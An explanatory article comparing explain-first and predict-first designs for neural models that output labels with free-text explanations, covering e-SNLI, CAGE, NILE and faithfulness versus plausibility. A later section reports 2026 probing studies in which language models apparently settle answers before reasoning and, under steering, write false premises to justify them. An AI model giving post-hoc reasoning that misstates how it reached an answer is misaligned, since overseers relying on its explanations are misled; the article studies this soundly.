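# Explaining before or after predicting: the order of label and natural language explanation in neural models

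## What the two orders are and how they are compared

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a question with a few possible answers, and returns a label, which is the answer it picks. Some classifiers also return a natural language explanation, a sentence or two of free text that gives a reason for the label. Many papers call this text a "rationale". Users can't tell from the label alone whether the model had a sensible reason for it, and anyone can read a sentence without training in machine learning.

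A system that returns both a label and an explanation can produce either one first. An explain-first system writes the explanation, then uses it as one of the inputs for predicting the label. A predict-first system picks the label, then writes an explanation with the label as one of the inputs. Researchers have built both kinds since at least 2018. They disagree about which order gives more accurate labels and which gives explanations that reveal more about the model.

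### The human explanations that models learn from

Much of the early work uses two datasets. The first is for natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs, and *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to it. In one example, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

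Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote these explanations. Each worker saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The highlighting rules depended on the label. For a contradiction, for instance, the worker had to highlight words in both sentences, while for a neutral pair the worker could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that would make sense to someone who had not seen the pair, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets.

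The team graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%, rising to nearly 20% for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the argument. Some workers also used templates, such as "Just because [whole premise] doesn't mean [whole hypothesis]." The team detected these explanations, which made up 11% of the dataset, and collected new ones. Such templates are uninformative, and they also go with particular labels. The "just because" template, for example, goes with neutral pairs. A classifier could therefore learn to predict the label from the template without understanding either sentence, a problem called label leakage. Removing the obvious templates does not remove subtler habits of wording.

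The second dataset, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The correct answer is "have fun", and the explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Here too, the crowd workers saw the correct answer before they wrote their explanations. CoS-E is far smaller than e-SNLI. Its two versions, v1.0 with three options per question and v1.11 with five, each have fewer than 10,000 training items.

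The people who wrote the explanations in both datasets worked in predict-first order. They saw the label and explained why it was right, and nobody recorded how they would have reasoned their way to it. Researchers can still train an explain-first model on this data, since each item is just an input, a label and an explanation, but the model learns to imitate text written by people who already knew the answer.

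### One joint probability, split two ways

Call the input *x*, the label *y* and the explanation *e*. A system that produces both outputs needs some estimate of p(y, e | x), the probability of a particular label together with a particular explanation, given the input. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, start from this quantity and split it with the ordinary multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. The rule allows two splits:

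Explain-first: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | x, e)

Predict-first: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y)

Each factor corresponds to a trainable component. In the explain-first line, p(e | x) is an explainer that receives only the input, and p(y | x, e) is a predictor that receives the input and the explanation. In the predict-first line, the predictor receives only the input, and the explainer receives the input and the label.

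Jang and Lukasiewicz illustrate this with a premise about a Land Rover driving across a river and the hypothesis that a vehicle is crossing a river. They use T5, a pretrained network that turns one piece of text into another, for every component. In the explain-first system, one T5 reads the two sentences and writes "A land rover is a vehicle." A second T5 reads the sentences with this explanation appended and outputs "entailment". In the predict-first system, the first T5 reads the sentences and outputs "entailment", and the second reads the sentences with that label appended and writes the explanation. Using the same network throughout matters because otherwise one order could do better simply by having a stronger model.

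Both equations are exact, so a system with the true joint probability could use either split and lose nothing. In practice, the orders can differ because one pair of factors may be easier for a network to learn to estimate than the other, and writing a correct sentence is harder than choosing among three labels. They can also differ because of how the system picks an output from its probabilities.

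### Why picking the likeliest item can change the answer

Suppose that for some input only three label-explanation pairs are possible:

| Label | Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | e1 | 0.4 |
| B | e2 | 0.3 |
| B | e3 | 0.3 |

A predict-first system that always chooses the most likely item at each step picks label B, because B has a total probability of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and label A has 0.4. It then chooses between explanations e2 and e3, which are equally likely given B.

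An explain-first system following the same rule starts by picking the most likely explanation, which is e1, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Label A is certain given e1, so the system answers A. The two systems therefore give different labels from the same probabilities.

The explain-first system chooses A because B's probability is split between two explanations, e2 and e3, while A's is concentrated on e1. This happens whether e2 and e3 are separate arguments or two wordings of the same one. If the probabilities are well calibrated, B is right 60% of the time on inputs like this one, so the system loses accuracy by committing to one explanation before choosing a label. It could recover by summing each label's probability over all the explanations, which gives B 0.6, or by sampling many explanations and taking a vote among the resulting labels. Committing to one explanation does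 return the most probable pair, (A, e1), which the predict-first system misses.

The disagreement disappears if both systems sample at random instead of taking the most likely item. The predict-first system draws B with probability 0.6 and then e2 with probability 0.5, so it produces (B, e2) with probability 0.3. The explain-first system draws e2 with probability 0.3 and then B with probability 1, so it also produces the pair with probability 0.3. The other two pairs also have the same probability in both systems, so the systems would be indistinguishable even over many draws.

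Real text generators complicate this in two ways. First, they usually choose one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and in greedy decoding they take the likeliest one at each step. If e2 and e3 begin with the same word and e1 begins with a different one, a greedy explain-first system compares 0.6 with 0.4, takes the shared word, and ends up at B after all. The label can therefore depend on how the explanations happen to be worded. Second, two real systems rarely share one joint distribution. Two separately trained pairs of networks each have their own. A single language model also has a separate distribution for each prompt, and nothing in its training forces the explain-first and predict-first distributions to match. Sampling would not make such systems identical.

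Experiments that compare the orders often use greedy decoding. Jang and Lukasiewicz used it to generate explanations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, where they switched the order by changing the prompt. They were studying how outputs respond to small edits of the input and wanted to avoid random variation. That is a sensible reason, but it remains unclear how much of a measured gap in accuracy is due to the order and how much to the decoding.

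### What the classifier is allowed to see

In the explain-first equation, the predictor takes both the input and the explanation. Many explain-first systems instead use an explanation-only classifier, which takes only the explanation and computes p(y | e) in place of p(y | x, e). With this change, the equation no longer factors the joint probability exactly. It also assumes sufficiency, meaning that the explanation alone contains everything needed to determine the label.

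Camburu and colleagues built their explain-first model this way because they found that most e-SNLI explanations allow a reader to work out the label, but they note that this does not always hold. For example, given the premise "A woman is in the park," the explanation "A woman is a person" correctly supports entailment when the hypothesis is that a person is in the park, and contradiction when the hypothesis is that there is no person in the park. A classifier that sees only the explanation must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. For the contradiction, the annotator could have avoided the problem by writing that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, which shows the label without the premise or hypothesis.

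It holds much less well for CoS-E. Classifiers that Jang and Lukasiewicz trained on the human explanations alone reached 97.90% accuracy on the e-SNLI test set but only 69.12% on the five-option version of CoS-E. The hamburger item suggests why, since a reader can infer "have fun" from "a good time" only if they can see that "have fun" is an option.

Giving the classifier the input *x* as well as the explanation *e* solves the woman-in-the-park problem, but it also allows the classifier to ignore *e*. Nothing in the equation prevents p(y | x, e) from being equal to p(y | x) for every explanation, in which case the system writes the explanation first but the explanation has no influence on the label. This cannot happen with an explanation-only classifier, which gets information about the input only through the explanation and so must use it even when it is inadequate.

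Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, test the sufficiency assumption by comparing a classifier trained on human explanations alone with one trained on the explanations and the input. If the explanations were sufficient, adding the input should not help. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that neither the predict-first design nor the explanation-only design offers a natural way to test how sensitive the label is to the explanation. Their own system writes one explanation for each possible label before it chooses a label.

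### Joint models

A joint model is one network trained to produce the label and the explanation together. The usual example is WT5, a version of T5 that writes the label and then the explanation in a single string. Jang and Lukasiewicz treat joint models as a third design because one network fits p(y, e | x) directly, without separate parts for predicting and explaining.

A model like WT5 is still predict-first. It generates text from left to right, so the label is fixed before the explanation begins, and every word of the explanation can depend on it. Unlike the two-network version, it uses the same weights for the label and the explanation. Training on explanations therefore changes the parameters that produce the label, so it can affect which labels the model predicts, even though an explanation generated at test time comes too late to affect the label it accompanies.

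The predict-first model of Camburu and colleagues sits between the two designs. One encoder turns the premise and hypothesis into a vector. A classifier reads the label from this vector, and a decoder uses the same vector to write the explanation, starting from the label as its first word. During training the decoder receives the correct label; at test time it receives whatever the classifier predicted. The training loss is a weighted sum:

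L_total = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation

The weight α keeps the explanation loss, which is summed over every word, from outweighing the label loss. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set. They did not tune for explanation quality, so comparing this model's explanations with those of a model tuned only to explain reflects the difference in tuning as well as order.

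### Faithful and plausible

Accuracy is easy to compare across orders, but explanations are harder because they can be good in two different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with an unconvincing explanation than with a persuasive one that has little to do with how the model arrived at its prediction.

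Models trained on e-SNLI or CoS-E mainly learn to write plausible explanations, because training rewards them for matching what a human wrote about why the label is correct, and that human knew nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that plausibility dominates in predict-first systems that train a separate generator on human explanations, and that such systems don't guarantee faithfulness.

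Even plausibility is hard to measure automatically. Researchers often use BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference text. Camburu and colleagues' predict-first model produced explanations that scored 22.40 against human references, while a third human explanation scored 22.51 against the other two. Despite the similar scores, they judged only about a third of the model's explanations for correctly labelled pairs to be correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human grading.

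Human grading does not help assess faithfulness, however. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because anyone who already knew the reasoning would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that depend on the correct labels, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should reveal the mistake. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

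The order determines whether the explanation can cause the label, but not whether the explanation is faithful. In a predict-first system, the explanation text cannot have caused the label, because the label came earlier. It may still describe the cause correctly, as a person can truthfully report a reason after acting on it. In an explain-first system whose classifier sees only the explanation, the text does cause the label, though Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith put the phrase "faithful-by-construction" in quotation marks when they discuss such pipelines. The text does not show why the explainer wrote that sentence and not another, and the classifier may be reacting to a telltale phrase instead of the argument. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating interpretability by design as a claim, to be tested in the same way as any other explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful,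 and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

### The same names for different things

Surveys differ in what they mean by "explain-then-predict". Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, reserve the term for systems that compute the label solely from the explanation. They call all other systems "predict-and-explain", including those that choose the label first and those that use chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. They include chain of thought because the model still sees the question when it answers. The name is a little odd for chain of thought, which is the most common way of explaining before predicting.

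*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes chain of thought from explain-then-predict by which model writes the text. In explain-then-predict, a separate model typically writes the explanation, while a large language model writes its own chain of thought. Siegel and colleagues instead describe chain of thought as a later name for explain-then-predict.

The most recent of these taxonomies is in Sun's (2026) Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun distinguishes predict-then-explain, explain-then-predict and joint systems, and puts chain of thought under a separate heading. Yet the formula for explain-then-predict, in which the predictor sees both the input and the explanation, is the same as the one for chain of thought except for one letter. Sun also cites *e-SNLI* as an example of explain-then-predict, although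 its classifier saw only the explanation. The work that introduced CoS-E is listed under predict-then-explain, although its main system generated an explanation and passed it to the classifier along with the question. Sun may have had in mind a second version, which explained a label that the model had already chosen.

These differences affect what a result means. A finding that "explain-then-predict" lowers accuracy may come from a classifier that did not receive the question as input. In that case, it is weak evidence about a language model that reasons before answering and still has the question in its input.

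## The case for explaining first: e-SNLI and CAGE

The simplest argument for explaining first is that people seem to work that way. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, they usually look for a reason before answering. Camburu and colleagues' first model picked the label and then justified it, but they called the reverse order "a more natural approach" to the task. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *e-SNLI-VE*, which applies both orders to images. Even Jang and Lukasiewicz, who argue for predicting first, grant that explaining first sounds more natural.

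This is weak evidence about networks. Camburu and colleagues do not show that people decide in this order, and a network could do well with an order that no person would use.

Camburu (2020) makes a better argument, based on causation, in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. In the predict-first model, the component that writes the explanation receives the encoded sentences and the chosen label but no information about how the classifier got from one to the other, so it has to come up with its own reason. Reversing the order gives the explanation a causal role. If the classifier receives only the sentence "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" and returns "contradiction", that sentence produced the label. Camburu claims only that this makes faithful explanations more likely.

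Shortcuts in the data provide another argument for explaining first. The people who wrote the SNLI hypotheses had habits that reveal the labels. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network that never receives the premise can still get 67% of the labels right. To test whether such a network could also produce correct explanations, they trained one hypothesis-only network to predict labels and another to write explanations. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second's explanations earned a total score of 6.83 out of 100. Correct explanations were therefore about ten times harder to reach through shortcuts than correct labels.

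This doesn't fully support making the label pass through an explanation, because an explanation-only classifier can predict the right label from a wrong explanation if the wording goes with that label. For example, a generator that has learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction could produce a contradiction-style sentence with a bad argument, and the classifier might still predict "contradiction". Camburu and colleagues did not connect a hypothesis-only generator to a classifier, so nobody knows how many of those 66 labels would still have been correct.

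### The two e-SNLI models

Both of their main models build on InferSent, an existing network for sentence pairs. InferSent encodes the premise as a vector *u* and the hypothesis as a vector *v*, each with 4,096 numbers. It then joins four vectors into one:

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

The third part holds the absolute differences between matching entries of the two vectors, and the fourth holds their products. A small three-layer classifier turns *f* into a label.

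The predict-first model keeps all of this and adds the explanation decoder. It reached 83.96% label accuracy on the test set, compared with 84.01% for InferSent without explanations. Both figures are averages over five training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so adding explanations did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The explanations were poor. Camburu and colleagues graded by hand the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, giving partial credit when an explanation gave only some of the necessary reasons. The model labelled 80 of these pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. About 28 of the 100 pairs therefore had both a correct label and a correct explanation.

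The explain-first system consists of two separately trained networks. The first, an explanation generator, has the same encoder and decoder as the predict-first model, but it has no label classifier and receives no label. This amounts to setting α to 0 in the predict-first model's weighted loss, so that only the explanation counts. The second network is a classifier that sees only the explanation. It reached 96.83% accuracy on the human explanations in the test set, which convinced the team that the task could be split this way. At test time, the generator produces an explanation and the classifier predicts a label from it.

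Camburu and colleagues also tried a second version of the writer with attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it writes. Without attention, the decoder works from one fixed vector for the whole pair.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | Perplexity | Decoder size | Settings chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-first | 83.96% | 34.68% | 10.58 | 512 | Label accuracy |
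| Explain-first, no attention | 81.59% | 49.80% | 8.95 | 1,024 | Perplexity |
| Explain-first, attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 6.10 | 1,024 | Perplexity |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next word of the human explanations, and lower is better. The percentages of correct explanations cover only pairs the model labeled correctly.

Explaining first lowered label accuracy by a little over two points, well beyond the variation between training runs. Most of the errors must come from the explanation generator, because the same classifier gets nearly 97% of the labels right from human explanations and only about 82% from generated ones. Camburu and colleagues thought a small loss of accuracy was worth accepting for more trust that the model's correct labels come from the right reasons.

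### What changed besides the order

Nearly half of the rise from 34.68% to 64.27% (14.47 of 29.59 points) came from adding attention to a model that already explained first, so the order does not account for all of it. Camburu and colleagues did not build a predict-first model with attention, which might well have improved by a similar amount.

The other 15.12 points separate the predict-first model from the explain-first model without attention, and these two also differ in several ways. The explain-first decoder is twice as large. It was trained only to generate explanations, whereas the predict-first model also had to learn labels. The team also tuned only the explain-first models for explaining. In her thesis, Camburu attributes the better explanations to choosing models by perplexity and using attention, and doesn't credit the order itself.

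The sample is also small. With roughly 80 graded explanations per model, each percentage has a standard error of five or six points, so a gap of 15 points is only about twice its own standard error. The full gap of nearly 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but we cannot tell from these three models how much of it is due to the order.

### Right labels from wrong explanations

Attention raised the share of correct explanations by more than 14 points but label accuracy by only 0.12. If the classifier used the arguments in the explanations, such an improvement should have produced noticeably better labels. The classifier seems to rely on something the weaker explanations already had.

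The grades also support this. At least half of the explanations behind correct labels earned less than full credit without attention, and at least a third did with attention. In one published example, the premise describes three firefighters coming out of a subway station, the hypothesis says they are putting out a fire inside it, and the correct label is "neutral". The explain-first model without attention wrote that the fact that "three firemen are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation no credit, but the classifier still returned "neutral". It could have done so just from the template "the fact that ... does not imply ...", which the team had identified as one of those typical of neutral pairs.

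That sentence is one word away from being right, and the team found such near misses frustrating. An explanation that strict grading scores as zero can still be mostly sound. But the example weakens the claim that a correct label from an explain-first model comes from the right reasons, because the design guarantees only that the label comes from the explanation.

That guarantee can still be useful when the label is wrong. Another premise describes three young men in hoods standing in the middle of a quiet street, facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that they are posing for a picture. The annotators chose "entailment". The explain-first model with attention chose "neutral", because standing in a street facing the camera does not mean posing for a picture. It also described the men as wearing camouflage, which the premise does not mention. A reader can see the text that led to the wrong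 answer, and may even find the answer reasonable.

These grades do not measure faithfulness, and Camburu warns in the thesis against reading them as if they did. The 64.27% is evidence that the explain-first model wrote more plausible explanations. The claim that they are also more faithful is based on the system's design, and this experiment did not test it.

### CAGE: explanations as extra knowledge

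Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, had a more practical reason for explaining first. They wanted higher accuracy on CommonsenseQA, whose questions depend on everyday facts that appear in neither the question nor the options. The dataset's creators had already tried giving a model the top 100 Google snippets for each option, which did not help much. Rajani and colleagues hoped that a language model had learned the relevant facts from its training text and could write them down for a classifier, which would make the explanations useful even if no person read them.

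The team collected the CoS-E explanations for this purpose and built a two-part system called CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). The explanation generator is OpenAI's original GPT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that the team trained further on the human explanations. The classifier is BERT, a pretrained text encoder widely used for classification at the time.

GPT can write in two modes, and only the prompt differs between them. In the "reasoning" mode, which is explain-first, the prompt has this form:

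[question], [option 1], [option 2], or [option 3]? commonsense says

In the "rationalization" mode, which is predict-first, the prompt also contains an answer:

[question], [option 1], [option 2], or [option 3]? [answer] because

In both modes, GPT learns to continue the prompt with the human explanation, and it writes at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The second mode's prompt includes the correct answer during training and the predicted answer afterwards. Rajani and colleagues do not count this mode's output as commonsense reasoning, because the prompt already contains the answer.

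In the explain-first mode, BERT then receives one sequence per option, containing the question, the explanation and that option, separated by markers. A small classifier on top predicts whether the option is the answer. The explanation is the same in every sequence. Because BERT also receives the question, it could in principle ignore the explanation, unlike the e-SNLI classifier.

GPT received only the same question and options as BERT, so its explanation cannot contain new facts about that question. The explanation can help BERT by supplying general knowledge from GPT's training or by emphasizing the relevant parts of the question. It can also pass on GPT's own prediction of the answer, in which case GPT has in effect chosen a label before BERT does.

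Rajani and colleagues call the reasoning mode their main approach and say that they tried the other mode "for the sake of completeness". CAGE is therefore mainly an explain-first system, and Jang and Lukasiewicz discuss it as one. Sun and others classify it differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) presents CAGE as a way to produce rationalizations. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) classes it as post-hoc because the explanation comes after the model is trained, but that is unrelated to whether the explanation precedes the label. Calderon and Reichart put it under "predict-and-explain", which is consistent with their broad use of the term.

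### What the explanations did for accuracy

Rajani and colleagues compared plain BERT with two versions that used explanations. One received human explanations only during training. The other received explanations that GPT generated in reasoning mode, during both training and testing. They tested all three models on the three-option and five-option versions of the dataset.

| System | Three options, development set | Three options, test set | Five options, test set |
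|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 63.8% | not reported | 56.7% |
| BERT with human explanations in training only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| CAGE | 72.6% | 64.7% | 55.7% |

CAGE beat plain BERT by 8.8 points on the three-option development set, far more than chance would produce with 950 questions. This comparison is cleaner than the paper's headline result, a 10-point gain over the previous best system on the test set. That system used GPT directly as a classifier and scored 54.8%, so some of the gain may come from replacing GPT with BERT as the classifier.

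The results with human explanations suggest how much room for improvement remains. When BERT received these explanations in both training and testing, its accuracy on the development set rose to 89.8%, or 84.5% with the question removed. Rajani and colleagues call this setting unfair because the annotators knew the correct answer and 58% of their explanations contain it. But the explanations did more than name the answer, since BERT reached 67.6% using only those that share no word with any option, compared with 63.8% without explanations.

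GPT's explanations name the answer much less often. They contain at least one of the options 43% of the time, and 21% of those contain the option BERT then chose, which is about 9% of all explanations. This is evidence against the simplest form of leakage, in which GPT writes the answer and BERT copies it, though GPT could still hint at an option without using its words.

These results favour having an explanation over having none, but they don't compare explaining first with predicting first. Rajani and colleagues write that the rationalization mode beat the previous best model by 6%, but their results tables have no row for that mode. The tables show a gain of about that size for BERT trained with human explanations. CAGE therefore provides little evidence about which order gives better labels.

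Rajani and colleagues observe that explanations raised accuracy on their task but lowered it on natural language inference. Three differences help explain the contrast. Camburu and colleagues gave their e-SNLI classifier only the explanation, while CAGE gave its classifier both the question and the explanation. Camburu and colleagues also generated explanations with a small recurrent network trained only on e-SNLI explanations, without a pretrained language model. Finally, the two sentences in a natural language inference problem already contain most of what the model needs, so an explanation has less to add.

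### Misleading explanations and human readers

To check that the content of the explanations mattered, Rajani and colleagues took 50 random questions and rewrote the explanations by hand to be misleading. For a question about what buying products can lead to if a couple has financial issues, the original explanation merely repeated one of the options, "being able to use", and the replacement was "buying more will alleviate stress". Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% they give as the baseline.

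A drop of 15 correct answers out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that BERT uses the explanation even when it also has the question. But the description of the test is not entirely clear, because Rajani and colleagues also refer to a model "trained on misleading explanations". If the training data included the altered explanations, the drop may reflect bad training rather than BERT's response to each explanation at test time. The one altered explanation they print also replaces a human explanation, so the result may not apply to explanations written by GPT.

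Rajani and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to guess the answer after seeing an explanation without its question. Across 400 examples, the guesses matched the model's answer 42% of the time for explanations from the reasoning mode, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. They thought this was low until they found that human explanations led people to the human answer only 52% of the time.

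Explanations from the rationalization mode also scored 42%. The two modes often produced identical sentences, or ones that differed only in word order or the option named. For a question about where a hiker put his food, the reasoning mode gave "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" and the rationalization mode gave "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies." *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* cites this similarity as a reason to doubt the rationalizations, since the answer in the prompt is their only connection to the model they are meant to explain. If deleting that answer barely changes the text, it can't contain much about the model's decision.

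The same similarity matters for the explain-first mode, because nobody could tell from the backpack sentence alone which mode produced it. In the explain-first mode, BERT reads the sentence before answering, whereas in the other mode the answer already exists. A user who sees only the finished output can't tell whether the explanation influenced the answer without knowing how the system works.

### Five options and other datasets

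On the five-option version, CAGE scored 55.7%, one point below plain BERT. The disappearance of the 8.8-point gain is a larger problem than the one-point gap, which could be noise. Rajani and colleagues called the result surprising.

The comparison is indirect because the gain was measured on a development set and the loss on a test set. With three answer options, CAGE scored 72.6% on the development set and 64.7% on the test set, a drop of 7.9 points, while BERT with human explanations in training dropped by 5.3. There is no test score for plain BERT on three options, so the original gain may have been smaller than 8.8 points on the test set.

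Rajani and colleagues found no obvious fault in the explanations and attributed the errors to BERT. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT still failed to choose "dresser drawers". BERT also confused options with similar meanings, even on questions it had answered correctly when there were only three options. The team suspected that appending an explanation to the question is too weak a signal, and that the classifier needs more explicit help finding the relevant part.

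The training data may also be part of the problem. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, lists many junk explanations in the five-option version of CoS-E. "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears 529 times, "health complications" appears 134 times, and another 522 explanations are variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together these make up about a tenth of the dataset. For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), one researcher sorted the whole development set by hand and found that 88.45% of the explanations added no background knowledge, which is what CAGE needs GPT to learn to supply.

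Bad data can't be the only cause, because BERT trained with these same human explanations reached 58.2%, 1.5 points above plain BERT. Noisy explanations may do little harm as an extra training signal but more harm when a language model imitates them and a classifier has to rely on the imitations. This is a guess, since nobody retrained CAGE on a cleaned version in these experiments.

Rajani and colleagues also tried the explanations on two other datasets. The model has to predict what happens next in a described video scene in SWAG, and choose the right ending to a short story in Story Cloze. GPT, trained only on CommonsenseQA, wrote the explanations, and the team then trained a new BERT on each dataset with the explanations included. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze.

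These losses are small, and there was less room to improve on plain BERT here than on CommonsenseQA. Some of the explanations were useless, such as "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar." Others pointed to the answer. In one story, the narrator goes dancing with friends and breaks someone's toe, and the correct ending is that the friends ask the narrator to stay home the next weekend. GPT's explanation was "the next weekend, i would be asked to stay home". Rajani and colleagues found other Story Cloze explanations that also pointed to the correct ending, but BERT was no more accurate with the explanations than without them.

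## One explanation for each possible label: NILE

Camburu and colleagues' explain-first system writes one explanation, which is supposed to justify the correct label. Kumar and Talukdar object that the generator must first determine that label. For example, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" explains a contradiction, and a generator that had classified the pair as an entailment would have written something else. On this view, explain-first systems resemble predict-first ones, because the generator chooses a label before writing the explanation. The classifier then only has to recover the label from the explanation, which e-SNLI's label-specific templates make easy.

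The firefighter example, where a template seemed to be enough for the classifier, fits the second half of this objection. The first half is less certain, because "A woman is a person" can support two different labels, so a generator could produce it before either label is determined. Whether a model has its answer before it starts writing is an empirical question, and researchers have recently begun to look for that answer inside language models.

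### Looking for the early label

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five language models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before its reasoning began, and used a simple probe to predict its answer after reasoning. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, every model's score was above 0.98. On logical deduction, the scores ran from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

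Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, which often changed the model's answer. Some models then generated a false premise that fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". But the researchers kept pushing throughout the reasoning, so this experiment doesn't show that the original answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

Other results from 2026 are mixed on whether models decide before they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes detect a model's decision to call an external tool before it had produced any reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically move from passing guesses to a stable answer partway through their reasoning, often in a single step. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability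 Is Not a Decision*, used a synthetic puzzle on which one model reached 98.7% accuracy with written reasoning. Before the reasoning, their probe recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance. They also warn that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write instead of a decision it has made. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, the probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer only 22.1%.

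So the objection seems strongest for questions that a model can answer without step-by-step reasoning. Most SNLI pairs are probably like this, because a classifier that reads only the two sentences gets over 91% of the labels right. A one-sentence explanation is also too short for much reasoning.

### Three generators and a processor

Kumar and Talukdar responded with NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), which generates one explanation in support of each possible label and then chooses a label. The generator therefore no longer has to produce the correct explanation on its own.

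The explanations come from three copies of the pretrained language model GPT-2, each with about 345 million parameters. Kumar and Talukdar trained one copy only on entailment pairs and their human explanations, another only on contradictions and the third only on neutral pairs. Each copy learned to write only one kind of explanation, so its prompt includes no label. At test time, each copy processes every pair, including those for which its label is wrong.

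In the paper's main example, the premise describes a white dog jumping to catch a red and green toy, and the hypothesis is "An animal is jumping to catch an object." The generators produce these explanations:

| Generator | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "A dog is an animal." | 0.8 |
| Contradiction | "A dog cannot be jumping to catch a toy and object simultaneously." | 0.0 |
| Neutral | "The object may not be a toy." | 0.2 |

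The explanation processor produces the scores. It is a fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder with about 125 million parameters. Entailment has the highest score, so NILE returns that label with the explanation "A dog is an animal".

NILE combines parts of both orders. Kumar and Talukdar use the explainer of a predict-first system, p(e | x, y), and run it once for every possible *y*. A model then takes these explanations as input and predicts the final label, as in an explain-first system. At about the same time, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently built a T5 system with the same structure in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

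### Three ways of scoring

Kumar and Talukdar tried three versions of the processor. Here t_E, t_C and t_N are the entailment, contradiction and neutral explanations. RoBERTa turns a text into a vector, a small trained layer turns that vector into F(text), and the processor calculates its scores from F(text).

The Independent version scores each explanation separately, with the same weights *w* each time:

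score(label) = w · F(t_label)

The score is supposed to measure whether the explanation is true. This scoring method needs all three explanations to be usable, and it ignores some information. For example, if the entailment generator writes "A dog is a cat", the sentence is a poor reason for entailment, but it also suggests that the pair is a contradiction.

The Aggregate version uses that hint. It calculates two numbers for each explanation, V₁ for evidence in favour of the claim and V₂ for evidence against it, and combines them as follows:

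score(entailment) = log(exp V₁(t_E) + exp V₂(t_C))

score(contradiction) = log(exp V₁(t_C) + exp V₂(t_E))

score(neutral) = V₁(t_N)

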